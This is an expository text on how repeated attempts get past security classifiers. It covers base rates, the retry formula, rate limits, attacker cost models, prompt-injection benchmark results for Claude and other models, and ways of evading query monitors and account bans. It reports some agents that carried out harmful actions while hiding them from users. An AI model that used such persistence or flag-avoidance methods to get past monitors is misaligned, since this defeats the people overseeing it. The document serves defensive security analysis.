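# Repeated attempts against security classifiers: retry costs, rate limits and the design of alarms

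## Detectors, thresholds and single verdicts

A security classifier is a program that decides which requests a service should answer and which it should refuse or send to a person for review. Spam filters are a familiar example. Banks run similar programs on card payments, and companies run them on network traffic. All of them sometimes flag legitimate requests and miss malicious ones, and the people who build them usually report the rates of these two errors for single requests. But attackers can try repeatedly, so a detector that stops most single attempts may still miss at least one in a series of ten thousand. The number of requests attackers can send depends on the resources each one takes, the limits the provider sets and how easily they can open a new account after losing an old one.

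This section uses two detectors as running examples. One guards a login page and must distinguish an account's owner from someone who is guessing the password or has stolen it. The other screens requests to an AI model, such as a chat assistant, for people seeking help with something dangerous, for instance a chemical weapon. In both settings, an *attempt* is one request that an attacker submits in the hope that it passes, and a *retry* is any attempt after the first. The detector's decision on one attempt is its *verdict*, which is either allow or flag. The provider decides what happens after a flag, and may refuse the request, ask for further proof of identity, call in a human reviewer or close the account.

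### Scores and thresholds

The detector normally bases its verdict on a score, which is higher for more suspicious requests. It flags a request if the score exceeds a *threshold* that the provider has chosen.

On login pages a common version is risk-based authentication, in which the service looks at the circumstances of a login as well as at the password. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, studied it on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of an online service belonging to the telecommunications company Telenor. For each feature of a login, such as the network address or the browser, their scoring rule divides how common the observed value is among all logins by how common it is in this user's own history, and then multiplies the ratios:

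score = [p(value 1) / p(value 1 | user)] × [p(value 2) / p(value 2 | user)] × … × [p(user | attack) / p(user | legitimate)]

The last factor compares how likely attackers are to target the account with how often its owner logs in. In an invented example, the owner logs in from a country that accounts for 30% of all logins and 99% of her own, with a browser that accounts for 20% of all logins and 90% of hers. Her ratios are about 0.30 and 0.22, with a product of 0.07. A stranger with her password logs in from a country that accounts for 1% of all logins and 0.1% of hers, with a browser that accounts for 20% of all logins and 5% of hers. His ratios are 10 and 4, with a product of 40. The last factor is the same for both, so his score is about 600 times hers, and a threshold almost anywhere in between would separate them.

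In real traffic, the owner and the stranger are harder to tell apart. The owner may log in from abroad on a new phone, and the stranger may deliberately connect from the owner's country. Users also mistype their passwords, so a failed login alone is weak evidence of an intruder. An AI-request classifier gets its score from a trained model rather than a formula like the one above, but legitimate and malicious requests still overlap, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask nearly the same question.

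Because the scores overlap, two kinds of error remain wherever the threshold lies. The *miss probability*, *m*, is the chance that the detector allows a malicious attempt. For someone guessing passwords, *m* also depends on the chance that the guess is right, since a wrong password fails whatever the risk score. The *false alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags. Raising the threshold lowers *f* but raises *m*.

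If a login service sets its threshold very low, as Wiefling and colleagues point out, it demands extra proof at every login and users might as well have two-factor authentication, in which everybody confirms each login with a second proof such as a code. With a very high threshold, the service never asks for extra proof, so anyone with a stolen password can log in. A threshold between these extremes can work well. In the Telenor data, the service could block more than 99% of attacks by people who had the right password and imitated part of the owner's usual setting, while rarely troubling owners. But the results can also be very sensitive to the exact threshold. A cruder scoring rule, which only checked for exact matches in the user's history, stopped 96% of attackers who used a VPN (a relay that disguises where traffic comes from) at one threshold and 53% at another a tiny fraction away.

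Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes the trade-off with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard tool of detection theory. The curve plots the share of attacks caught, 1 − *m*, against *f* for every possible threshold. At one end the detector flags nothing (*m* = 1, *f* = 0), and at the other it flags everything (*m* = 0, *f* = 1). Flagging at random gives the straight line between these ends, so a detector is useful only if its curve rises above that line. The provider can move along the curve by changing the threshold, but needs a better detector to raise the curve.

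A provider should choose its point on the curve according to the harm each error does. In its authentication guidelines, NIST, the US standards agency, requires fingerprint and face recognition systems to accept an impostor no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, and says they should reject the rightful user less than 5% of the time. This means *m* is at most 0.01%, while *f* may approach 5%, which is 500 times that limit. NIST allows more false rejections because the rightful user can repeat the measurement or log in another way. An impostor can also repeat the measurement, and the same guidelines limit consecutive failures.

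### The base-rate problem

An AI-request classifier could not run at a false alarm rate anywhere near 5%. Suppose that a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day, and that its classifier runs at *f* = 0.05%, the flag rate that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured on production traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The classifier then flags one harmless request in 2,000, or 5,000 a day. If 100 real attacks also arrive that day and the classifier catches 95 of them (*m* = 5%), then 95 of the day's 5,095 flags, or 1.9%, are real attacks. A reviewer has to read about 54 flagged requests for every attack found.

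Most people expect a far higher share of alarms to be real attacks when a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless request in 2,000. They overlook the base rate, the share of attacks in all traffic, which is about one in 100,000 here. The table compares this example with two other thresholds for the same traffic. The error rates in its second and third rows are assumptions chosen to show the direction of the effect.

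| Threshold | *m* | *f* | Attacks caught (of 100) | False flags per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 5% | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Lower | 1% | 0.5% | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Higher | 20% | 0.005% | 80 | 500 | 13.8% |

The lower threshold catches four more attacks and adds 45,000 false flags. Even if the classifier caught every attack, with *f* still at 0.05%, only 2.0% of flags would be real, because the number of false flags would not change. For half the flags to be real with 95 attacks caught, *f* would have to fall to roughly one in 100,000.

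Axelsson reached the same order of magnitude for intrusion detectors, which search computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, which gives a base rate of two in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 would do far more harm, even with perfect detection. If every ten records count as one event, the network has 100,000 events a day and would produce 100 false alarms and two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms.

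He acknowledged that his traffic figures were assumptions, and he had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He drew instead on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested to him that most people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. His practical conclusion depends partly on that evidence, though his arithmetic does not. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper, explains that acting on every signal is costly when most signals are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

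On login pages, unlike in the previous two examples, attacks can make up a large part of the traffic. Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, cite a count by Akamai, a company that carries web traffic for other firms, in which 3.6 billion of 8.3 billion login attempts in November 2017 were guesses. They suggest that the share also varies and might be 1% at some times and 50% at others. In their example, 95% of malicious logins are failures with one of the 100 most common passwords, compared with 0.5% of harmless logins, so such a failure is 190 times as frequent among attacks. If half the traffic is malicious, the chance that such a failure comes from an attacker is 99.5%. If 1% is malicious, the chance falls to about 66%, and at the AI service's rate of one in 100,000 it would be 0.2%. If a provider sets a threshold during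 a week with many attacks, a much larger share of its flags will be false alarms when attacks are rare.

How many false flags a provider can tolerate depends on what it does with flagged requests. Refusing 5,000 harmless requests out of 10 million is a nuisance, and many of the people affected will rephrase and carry on. Closing an account at every flag would, on the same numbers, penalize users for about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. In either case, the provider cannot lower the threshold far enough to eliminate misses, because false flags would overwhelm the service first.

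### One verdict and many attempts

Both *m* and *f* describe what happens to one request, but an attacker is seldom interested in just one. He needs only one success, can often ignore earlier failures, and decides how often to try. His *attempt budget*, *n*, is the number of attempts he can make given his money, his time, the identities he can use and the provider's limits. The risk from a miss probability of 5% or 0.1% depends on whether that budget is three attempts or a million.

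Password guessers already succeed by making many attempts that are each unlikely to work. Herley and Schechter summarise studies of leaked passwords, which repeatedly find that about 100 passwords cover on the order of 5% of accounts. Someone who tries those passwords across a large service will fail nearly every time but still get into many accounts.

The obvious defence against repeated attempts is a *rate limit*, a cap on requests or failures, either within some period or in total. NIST's general rule for logins allows at most 100 consecutive failures with one means of authentication on one account, after which the service must disable it. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, an item in a security checklist for web applications, allows up to 100 failures an hour on a single account. Although both figures are 100, the hourly cap permits 2,400 failures every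 day. Limits on AI services often restrict volume instead. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes caps on the number of requests and the amount of text that a customer's software may send and receive per minute. Under such caps, a flagged request uses no more of the allowance than a harmless one of the same size.

Every limit also needs a *counting key*, the unit for which the provider keeps a separate count. The login rules above count by account, and Anthropic counts by customer organisation. Other providers may count by network address, device, payment card or target. The choice of key matters as much as the size of the limit, because an attacker who spreads guesses over a million accounts may never come near a per-account limit.

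Failed attempts leave evidence, which helps the defender. Suppose one attacker sends 5,000 attempts to the AI classifier in the worked example, which raises 5,000 false flags a day. At *m* = 5%, if each attempt has the average chance of success, about 250 get through and about 4,750 are flagged. That is nearly as many flags as the 10 million harmless requests produce. At the average rate, a customer who sends 100 harmless requests a day would be flagged once in 20 days. Because of the base-rate problem, a single flag is nearly useless as proof of bad intent, but thousands of flags on one account are much stronger evidence, and a provider can build alarms that count them.

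Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, measured how detectable such persistence can be. Their simulated attacker saw only an image classifier's answers and altered a picture gradually until the classifier mislabelled it. Without monitoring, the attacker succeeded in all 100 trials, after an average of 63 queries against an ordinary model and 72 against one trained to resist such attacks. The researchers then added simple monitors that compared each new query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to one of them. The alarm came before the attacker succeeded in 66 to 92 of the 100 trials, depending on the monitor and the model. The researchers compare this with failed logins, where nobody expects a service to allow unlimited guesses. But their test had one attacker and one query history, while a real service has many customers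 at once. The provider has to be able to tell that the attempts come from the same person before it can count them as evidence against him.

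## How the chance of getting through grows with the number of attempts

An attacker can keep trying until the provider connects his attempts and acts on them, and each attempt adds to his chance of at least one success. The simplest calculation of that chance treats the attempts as independent, like rolls of a die. In most tests of real systems, the chance rises more slowly than this calculation predicts, largely because some targets are much harder than others.

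### Independent attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *m* of passing, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *m*, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *m*)², and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. The attacker gets through unless all of them fail, so:

success within *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

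The AI-request classifier in the previous section has a miss probability of *m* = 5%, so an attacker has a 40% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 59. The table shows the formula's results for three stronger detectors.

| *m* | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
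| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Each row nearly repeats the one above it, shifted one column to the right, because the result depends almost entirely on the product *n* × *m*. If a detector misses a tenth as many attacks, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps a lot if attempts are expensive or the provider caps them, but very little if they cost almost nothing.

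The product *n* × *m* is also the average number of successes in *n* attempts, even if the attempts influence each other. The chance of at least one success can never exceed this average. If a provider can limit an attacker to 100 attempts with an average miss probability of 0.01%, the attacker's chance of success is at most 1%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *m*, an attacker needs 1/*m* attempts on average, including the successful one. To see why, call this average *W*. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *m* it fails and he still needs *W* more on average. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *m*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*m*. At *m* = 0.1%, he needs 1,000 attempts on average.

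If a classifier has a miss rate of *m*, an attacker's chance of getting through reaches 50% after *n* attempts, where (1 − *m*)^*n* = 1/2. This gives about 0.69/*m* attempts (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), or 693 at *m* = 0.1%. The average number of attempts needed is higher, at 1,000, because a few unlucky attackers need very many, and about 5% are still failing after 3,000. After 1,000 attempts, 63% of attackers would have succeeded, so a miss rate of one in a thousand does not protect against a thousand attempts.

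The real chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Someone who guesses a random four-digit code without repeating a guess has an *n*/10,000 chance of finding it within *n* guesses, because each wrong guess leaves fewer codes to try. After 5,000 guesses his chance is 50%, where the formula gives 39%, and after 10,000 he is certain to have found it. When people choose their own passwords, a guesser starts with the most popular ones, so later guesses are less likely to be right than early ones.

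### Sending the same request again

For a deterministic detector, which always gives the same verdict on the same request, *m* is the share of malicious requests that pass. An attacker gains nothing by sending a flagged request another 1,000 times, unless the provider changes the detector in the meantime. Otherwise, the attacker has to alter the request. A small alteration will often get the same verdict, so 1,000 slightly different requests may be equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts.

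A randomised detector can give different verdicts on the same request, so each repetition gives the attacker a new chance to get through. Some defences add random noise to an input to disrupt whatever the attacker has put there. Language models also normally choose each word partly by chance, so they may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the resulting weakness the "nag factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker submits the same input every time and sees only the classifier's answer. They have in mind situations where a query takes few resources and carries little risk, while a single success is worth a lot.

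The proof compares a randomised image classifier with a deterministic version that draws its random noise once and reuses it for every query. On a single query, the two versions are right equally often on average, because the fixed noise came from the same random source. If the randomised version labels a given picture correctly with probability *p*, it is right on all *N* queries with probability *p*^*N*, which shrinks as *N* grows unless *p* is 0 or 1. The deterministic version repeats its first answer, so its chance of being right on all *N* queries is still *p*. At *p* = 99%, the randomised version has a 37% chance of labelling the picture correctly on all 100 queries, compared with 99% for the deterministic version.

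This advantage holds on average and may fail for an individual picture. If the fixed noise causes an error on some picture, the attacker succeeds at once and can repeat the attack at will, whereas the randomised version might have taken several attempts to fool. The proof also covers only attackers who resend an identical input. An attacker who changes his request still gets new chances against a deterministic detector.

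To measure the effect, the researchers tested randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. This defence adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. To find how often it would get each test picture wrong, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of the picture, split the results into groups and counted each group's majority as one prediction. The deterministic version used the same noise patterns for every prediction.

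The deterministic version was more robust than the randomised one in every comparison, including the one with the original design's 100 copies per vote. Its accuracy stayed level as the attacker made more attempts, while the randomised version's kept falling. A vote among more copies varies less from one prediction to the next, so larger votes should weaken the nag factor, but 100 copies did not remove it.

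Fixing the noise can make a defence less robust. Lucas and colleagues also built deterministic versions of three randomised defences and attacked them with methods that exploit full knowledge of the model. Two were about as robust as the originals. The third, which cleans the picture with an image-generating model before classifying it, classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly in its original form but 67% when the noise never changed. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised this to 83%, and with three patterns the difference disappeared. Someone who resends one picture to a classifier with three patterns gets at most three different results, so a designer may be able to keep the benefit of varied noise without giving attackers unlimited chances.

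Human reviewers are inconsistent too. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a reviewer supervising an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as e-mail and databases. In one version, an attacker fully controlled the agent, and the reviewer's approval was the only safeguard. The simulated reviewer never tired and missed 10% of harmful requests, but the agent still managed a severe action in 92.6% of runs because it could keep asking. In another version, the reviewer did tire, but the system automatically refused everything after a set number of requests. The agent managed a severe action in 17.3% of runs with a limit of one request, and in 97.8% with a limit of eight. The reviewer's error rates are assumptions, so these figures illustrate how errors add up under repetition and don't measure how real reviewers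 perform.

### When some cases are harder than others

An average miss probability usually combines easy cases with hard ones. Retrying doesn't help when a case is practically impossible, or when the attacker has already succeeded at an easy one, so the average overstates how much retries help. The next table gives the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds at least once, for three invented sets of cases that all have an average *m* of 1%.

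| Difficulty of the cases | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | 100 attempts each | 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have *m* = 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| A tenth have *m* = 9.1%, the rest 0.1% | 1% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 66.9% |
| A tenth have *m* = 10%, the rest 0% | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

One attempt at each case would not distinguish these sets, but after 100 attempts they look completely different. By then, attempts have succeeded on almost all the easy cases in the middle row, and each further attempt at a remaining case has a 0.1% chance of success, a tenth of the original average.

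Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give the general rule. Within each case the retry formula applies with that case's own miss probability, and the overall success rate is the average of the results:

success within *n* attempts = 1 − average of (1 − *m*)^*n* over all cases

When *m* varies between cases, the average chance of getting through in *n* attempts is never higher than the retry formula gives for the average *m*, because (1 − *m*)^*n* falls steeply at first as *m* rises and then levels off. If two cases start with the same *m*, lowering it in one therefore prevents more breaches than raising it by the same amount in the other adds.

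The flattening protects a provider only against attackers who have to stay with one case, such as someone who wants to get into a particular person's account. An attacker who can pick a new case at random for each attempt, such as someone who will settle for any account, never gets stuck on a hard one. With an average success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give him a 63% chance of getting through at least once, whichever row of the table applies.

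### Two hundred attempts at each scenario

Anthropic publishes both the share of prompt injection attempts that succeed and the number of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, hoping the agent will obey it. Each hidden instruction is one attempt, and *m* is the chance that it works.

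Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, covers 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each, 8,000 in all. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that had already been used in the same scenarios against earlier models. When Opus 5 could reason at length before acting, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45. If all scenarios had been equally hard and the attempts independent, Shade would have had a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in each scenario, and would have done so in about 27 of the 40. It succeeded in only 13, and luck could hardly explain so large a difference.

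Anthropic repeated the tests with probes, extra safeguards that inspect tool output and flag text resembling an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The success rate fell to 0.18% of attempts. That rate predicts about 12 breached scenarios, but the actual number was 4. Other models in the same tests show similar gaps between the predicted and actual numbers. The predictions below come from the retry formula, and all the results are for models reasoning at length.

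| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Predicted scenarios breached (of 40) | Actual scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 27 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 with probes | 0.18% | 12 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 40 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with probes | 2.09% | 39 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with probes | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 24 | 8 |
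| Claude Mythos 5 with probes | 0.41% | 22 | 11 |

For Opus 4.8, the formula predicts that no scenario would withstand 200 attempts, but 17 of the 40 did. The results for Sonnet 5 with probes are close enough to the prediction that the scenarios could all be equally difficult. For Mythos 5, the probes slightly reduced the share of successful attempts, but attacks succeeded in three more scenarios than without them. That may be chance, since each of the two tests had fewer than 40 successes. A safeguard can also lower the average *m* without reducing the number of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds.

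Differences between scenarios may not be the whole explanation. If Shade tried many variations of one idea within a scenario, those attempts would tend to succeed or fail together, which would also concentrate the successes in a few scenarios. The counts are not enough to separate the two effects. In either case, putting the average success rate into the retry formula overestimates how many scenarios are breached.

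The successes were even more concentrated when Opus 5 operated programs through a graphical interface. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 successes came in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore 7.5%. An attacker targeting that scenario has an even chance of success after nine attempts, although the average rate suggests 128. The formula predicts at least one success in about nine scenarios, but all 200 attempts at each of the other 13 failed, so the average overstates how vulnerable those scenarios were.

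Anthropic describes the conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker. Shade could optimise against the test scenarios themselves and had many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker does not know exactly how the target is set up and is more likely to be detected with each attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests.

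Figures for earlier models show the success rate flattening as attempts accumulate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks got past that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts, not far from the actual figure, but 99% after 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt. Under independence this would reach 98% by the 20th attempt, but the actual rate was 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

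### Fifteen attempts, and a quarter of a million

The Opus 5 system card also reports results for Anthropic's and other companies' models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they had worked on a range of models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

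| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The gap for Opus 5 is small, and rounding could explain most of it, because a true rate of 0.15% would be rounded to 0.2% but would predict 2.2%. With so few attempts and such a low *m*, the attacker has not yet used up the easy cases. The prediction for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly twice the actual figure. A single attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

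The benchmark builds on a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. About 12,000 attempts targeted Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 0.5% succeeded. If those attempts had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios that counted, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have breached about 30 scenarios, but participants breached 13. The comparison is rough because participants chose where to spend their effort.

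For every model, the total number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is compatible with the flattening in Anthropic's tests, which counted the scenarios broken at least once. The total here includes repeated successes in the same scenario, and participants could switch scenarios whenever they liked. Against some models, successes came faster after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants were reusing an approach that had worked. Attackers who learn from verdicts in this way can raise *m* as they go, which the retry formula does not account for.

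Dziemian and colleagues also reran a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten. Many failed the second time, as expected from models that answer partly at random, but on the Claude and GPT models at least half succeeded again. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5% chance, a rerun would succeed about once in 200 tries. The 0.5% average evidently combines a great many attempts that have almost no chance with a few that have a chance of about 50%. An attacker who has found one of those few can send it again, and three tries at 50% give an 88% chance of at least one success.

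### Repeats that were nearly independent

In one measurement by Aljumaily and colleagues, repeated attempts behaved almost as the retry formula assumes. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that anyone can download, to summarise a text with a harmless test instruction hidden in it. They phrased the instruction six ways, with and without a warning to the model to ignore such instructions. The test had 174 prompts, each answered twice, and 24 answers for each combination of phrasing and warning.

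The most effective phrasing worked in 12 of 24 cases without the warning and 11 of 24 with it. A check for independence between attempts gave a dispersion ratio of 1.24. This ratio is the observed variation in results divided by the variation expected from independent attempts, so 1 would mean complete independence.

From these rates they calculated that an attacker who knows the best phrasing and faces no warning would have an 86.1% chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 99.6% chance within ten. If he resends one prompt instead, his chance within ten attempts drops to 93.6%, because he may have picked a less effective prompt. Varying the request gains him only six percentage points in this case, since the model's randomness can already produce a different result each time he sends the same prompt.

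The percentages for ten attempts are calculated from single-attempt rates, and nobody observed a campaign of that length. With only 24 answers, the true rate for the best phrasing could be anywhere between about 31% and 69%. Two answers per prompt are also weak evidence of how a long series would go. The researchers did not keep the individual results and had to reconstruct their counts from printed percentages, so others cannot recheck the dispersion ratio from the original data. The finding supports near-independence only for one small model and one kind of task.

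Attempts can be independent within each task and still produce a flat curve overall, as a larger test by the same researchers shows. They ran two Qwen models on 13 tasks, with 156 attack episodes for each model and defence. From the success rate on each task, they calculated the chance of success over repeated attempts, again treating attempts at the same task as independent. The table gives the results for an attacker who uses the best phrasing against each defence. Its last column applies the retry formula to the average success rate for one attempt, as if all 13 tasks were equally hard.

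| Model and defence | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 10 attempts if tasks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, warning only | 77% | 83% | 85% | almost 100% |
| Larger model, warning and marking of untrusted text | 44% | 52% | 60% | 99.7% |
| Smaller model, marking and a detector | 21% | 32% | 38% | 91% |
| Larger model, fixed rules for each action | 23% | 23% | 23% | 93% |

The calculation assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, so all of the flattening comes from differences between tasks. The individual figures are uncertain. The 60% in the second row, for instance, has a range of 38% to 83%.

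The last row is close to the deterministic extreme, because a separate program checked every action the agent proposed against fixed rules. The larger model nearly always proposed what the attacker wanted, so the outcome depended on the rules. They let through the attacks on three of the 13 tasks and stopped the other ten, however many times the attacker tried. The smaller model proposed the attacker's action less consistently, and behind the same rules the attacker's success rate rose from 12% with one attempt to 23% with ten. Retries made up for the model's inconsistency, but only on tasks where the rules already had a gap. The test used only a fixed set of attacks, and a different kind of request might get around the rules. In the researchers' simulations, attackers who varied the details of the harmful action got past these checks more often.

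### How the curve continues

Attackers may make more attempts than a test does, so it matters how the chance of getting through changes beyond the tested number. Researchers have looked mainly at jailbreaks, in which someone tries to get a prohibited answer from a model by sending a request many times or in many versions. They disagree about how quickly further attempts succeed in the last cases where all earlier ones have failed.

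According to earlier work by Hughes and colleagues, the share of cases still unbroken follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts removes the same fraction of what remains. If all cases were equally hard, the retry formula would apply and the share would fall faster, along an exponential curve, with each further attempt removing the same fraction. Suppose half the cases are still unbroken after 100 attempts. On an exponential curve, 0.1% would be unbroken after 1,000. On a power law where four times as many attempts halve the unbroken share, it would be 16% after 1,000 attempts and 5% after 10,000.

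Halder and colleagues argue that the share of unbroken cases can follow a power law or an exponential curve, that both occur, and that the hardest cases determine which one appears. If some cases are almost perfectly safe, they survive a very large number of attempts and the curve follows a power law. If even the hardest case has a noticeable chance of being broken, the curve eventually becomes exponential. In their experiments, one small model had cases with practically no chance of an unsafe answer when nobody was attacking it. Under a strong attack, even its safest cases gave unsafe answers about 10% of the time, and its share of unbroken cases fell much faster than a power law would allow. The curve for a stronger commercial model under attack stayed close to a power law.

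In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both parts of this account. In his model, no single power law fits, because of how the difficulty of cases varies. The unbroken share falls slowly at first and then gradually faster, though never as fast as an exponential. He tested his theory on five downloadable language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Curves fitted to at most 100 variants of each request correctly predicted the results for 10,000. The theory assumes that the attacker draws every variant in the same random way, so it does not cover attackers who improve their requests as they go.

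He attributes the exponential stretch to the limited size of the test sets. Any finite collection of requests has a hardest one, and if each attempt at that request has some chance of succeeding, the share of requests still unbroken will eventually fall exponentially as attempts increase. A larger collection would probably contain harder requests and delay the exponential fall. If he is right, an exponential finish in a test of 400 requests reflects which 400 were chosen, and a provider would be wrong to expect the same for requests outside the test.

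## What an attempt costs and when an attack stops paying

With enough attempts, an attacker will get past almost any detector that has a gap, but each attempt costs him money. If he is after profit, he will give up once a success costs more than it brings in, even if he is certain to succeed eventually. A provider can therefore make attacks unprofitable with a detector that still misses some of them, as long as failed attempts cost the attacker enough.

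### Paying for attempts and paying for flags

An attacker bears some costs on every attempt, whether or not it passes. An AI service may charge for each request. The attacker also needs computing power, and he or a program has to write the requests. Each attempt takes time, which matters if the owner of a stolen password may soon change it. Together these make up the *attempt cost*, *c*.

Other costs arise only when the detector flags an attempt. The provider may close the account, and the attacker then loses what he put into it, such as the purchase price, a verified phone number or unspent credit. The *replacement cost*, *a*, is what he has to spend on a new account. Many providers tolerate a few flags before they act, and the *flag allowance*, *s*, is the number an account may collect. Each flag uses up 1/*s* of this allowance, so it costs the attacker *a*/*s* on average.

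A flag can also lead to an investigation. If one closed account in 10,000 led to a fine of $50,000, the average penalty would be $5 per closed account, which the attacker could add to *a*. On login pages the accounts belong to the victims, so when one is locked the guesser loses a target but no money. He may have to replace the network address he was guessing from.

Attack researchers have often ignored these differences. As Eykholt and colleagues complain, they usually assume that an attacker can query a classifier freely and without limit. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object to the usual practice of measuring an attack by its total number of queries. On a social network, a user can upload hundreds of harmless pictures without consequences, while a few forbidden ones may end the account. They propose this measure instead:

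cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

The base cost corresponds to *c* and the extra cost to *a*/*s*.

To see how many flags existing attacks cause, the researchers ran five established methods of gradually altering a picture until an image classifier mislabels it. Most of the pictures were harmless, so they treated each picture's original label as the forbidden one. A query counted as flagged if the classifier still gave that label, whatever the altered picture showed. Depending on the method and the kind of alteration, a typical attack took between 328 and 9,731 queries, of which 50% to 84% were flagged.

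The researchers then designed versions that cause 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags but need more unflagged queries. They tried one of these on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original method needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the new version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If seven flags ended an account, the attacker would use up about 25 accounts with the original and 12 with the new version. At an assumed one cent per query and $5 per account, the original would cost about $125 and the new version about $60. If flags had no consequences, the new version would cost more, $3.11 compared with $2.25. The bans are hypothetical, because the company sells its detector to customers who are expected to submit such pictures.

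Whether other versions would be worthwhile depends on how much more a flag costs than an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on large social networks, but call this an educated guess. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations, and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. With seven flags per account, Twitter's limit allows about 340 posts per flag in one day and about 1,000 in three, so the lower end of the range looks better supported. One of their methods avoids about 340 flags per picture but makes about 1.1 million extra queries. It would be worthwhile only if a flag cost more than about 3,300 times as much as a query, and the published rules are too vague to show whether it does.

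Avoiding an alarm can make an attack take much longer, even when no single query is flagged. Eykholt and colleagues let their simulated attacker hide its queries among harmless ones to escape a monitor that compares recent queries. Its successful runs then took about 110 rounds on average instead of three, and it still succeeded in only 23 of 100 trials, up from 13.

### The price of one success

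Suppose that each attempt passes with probability *m*, that the detector flags every attempt that fails, and that *s* flags end an account. The attacker needs 1/*m* attempts on average for one success. All but one of them fail, which makes (1 − *m*)/*m* flags, so:

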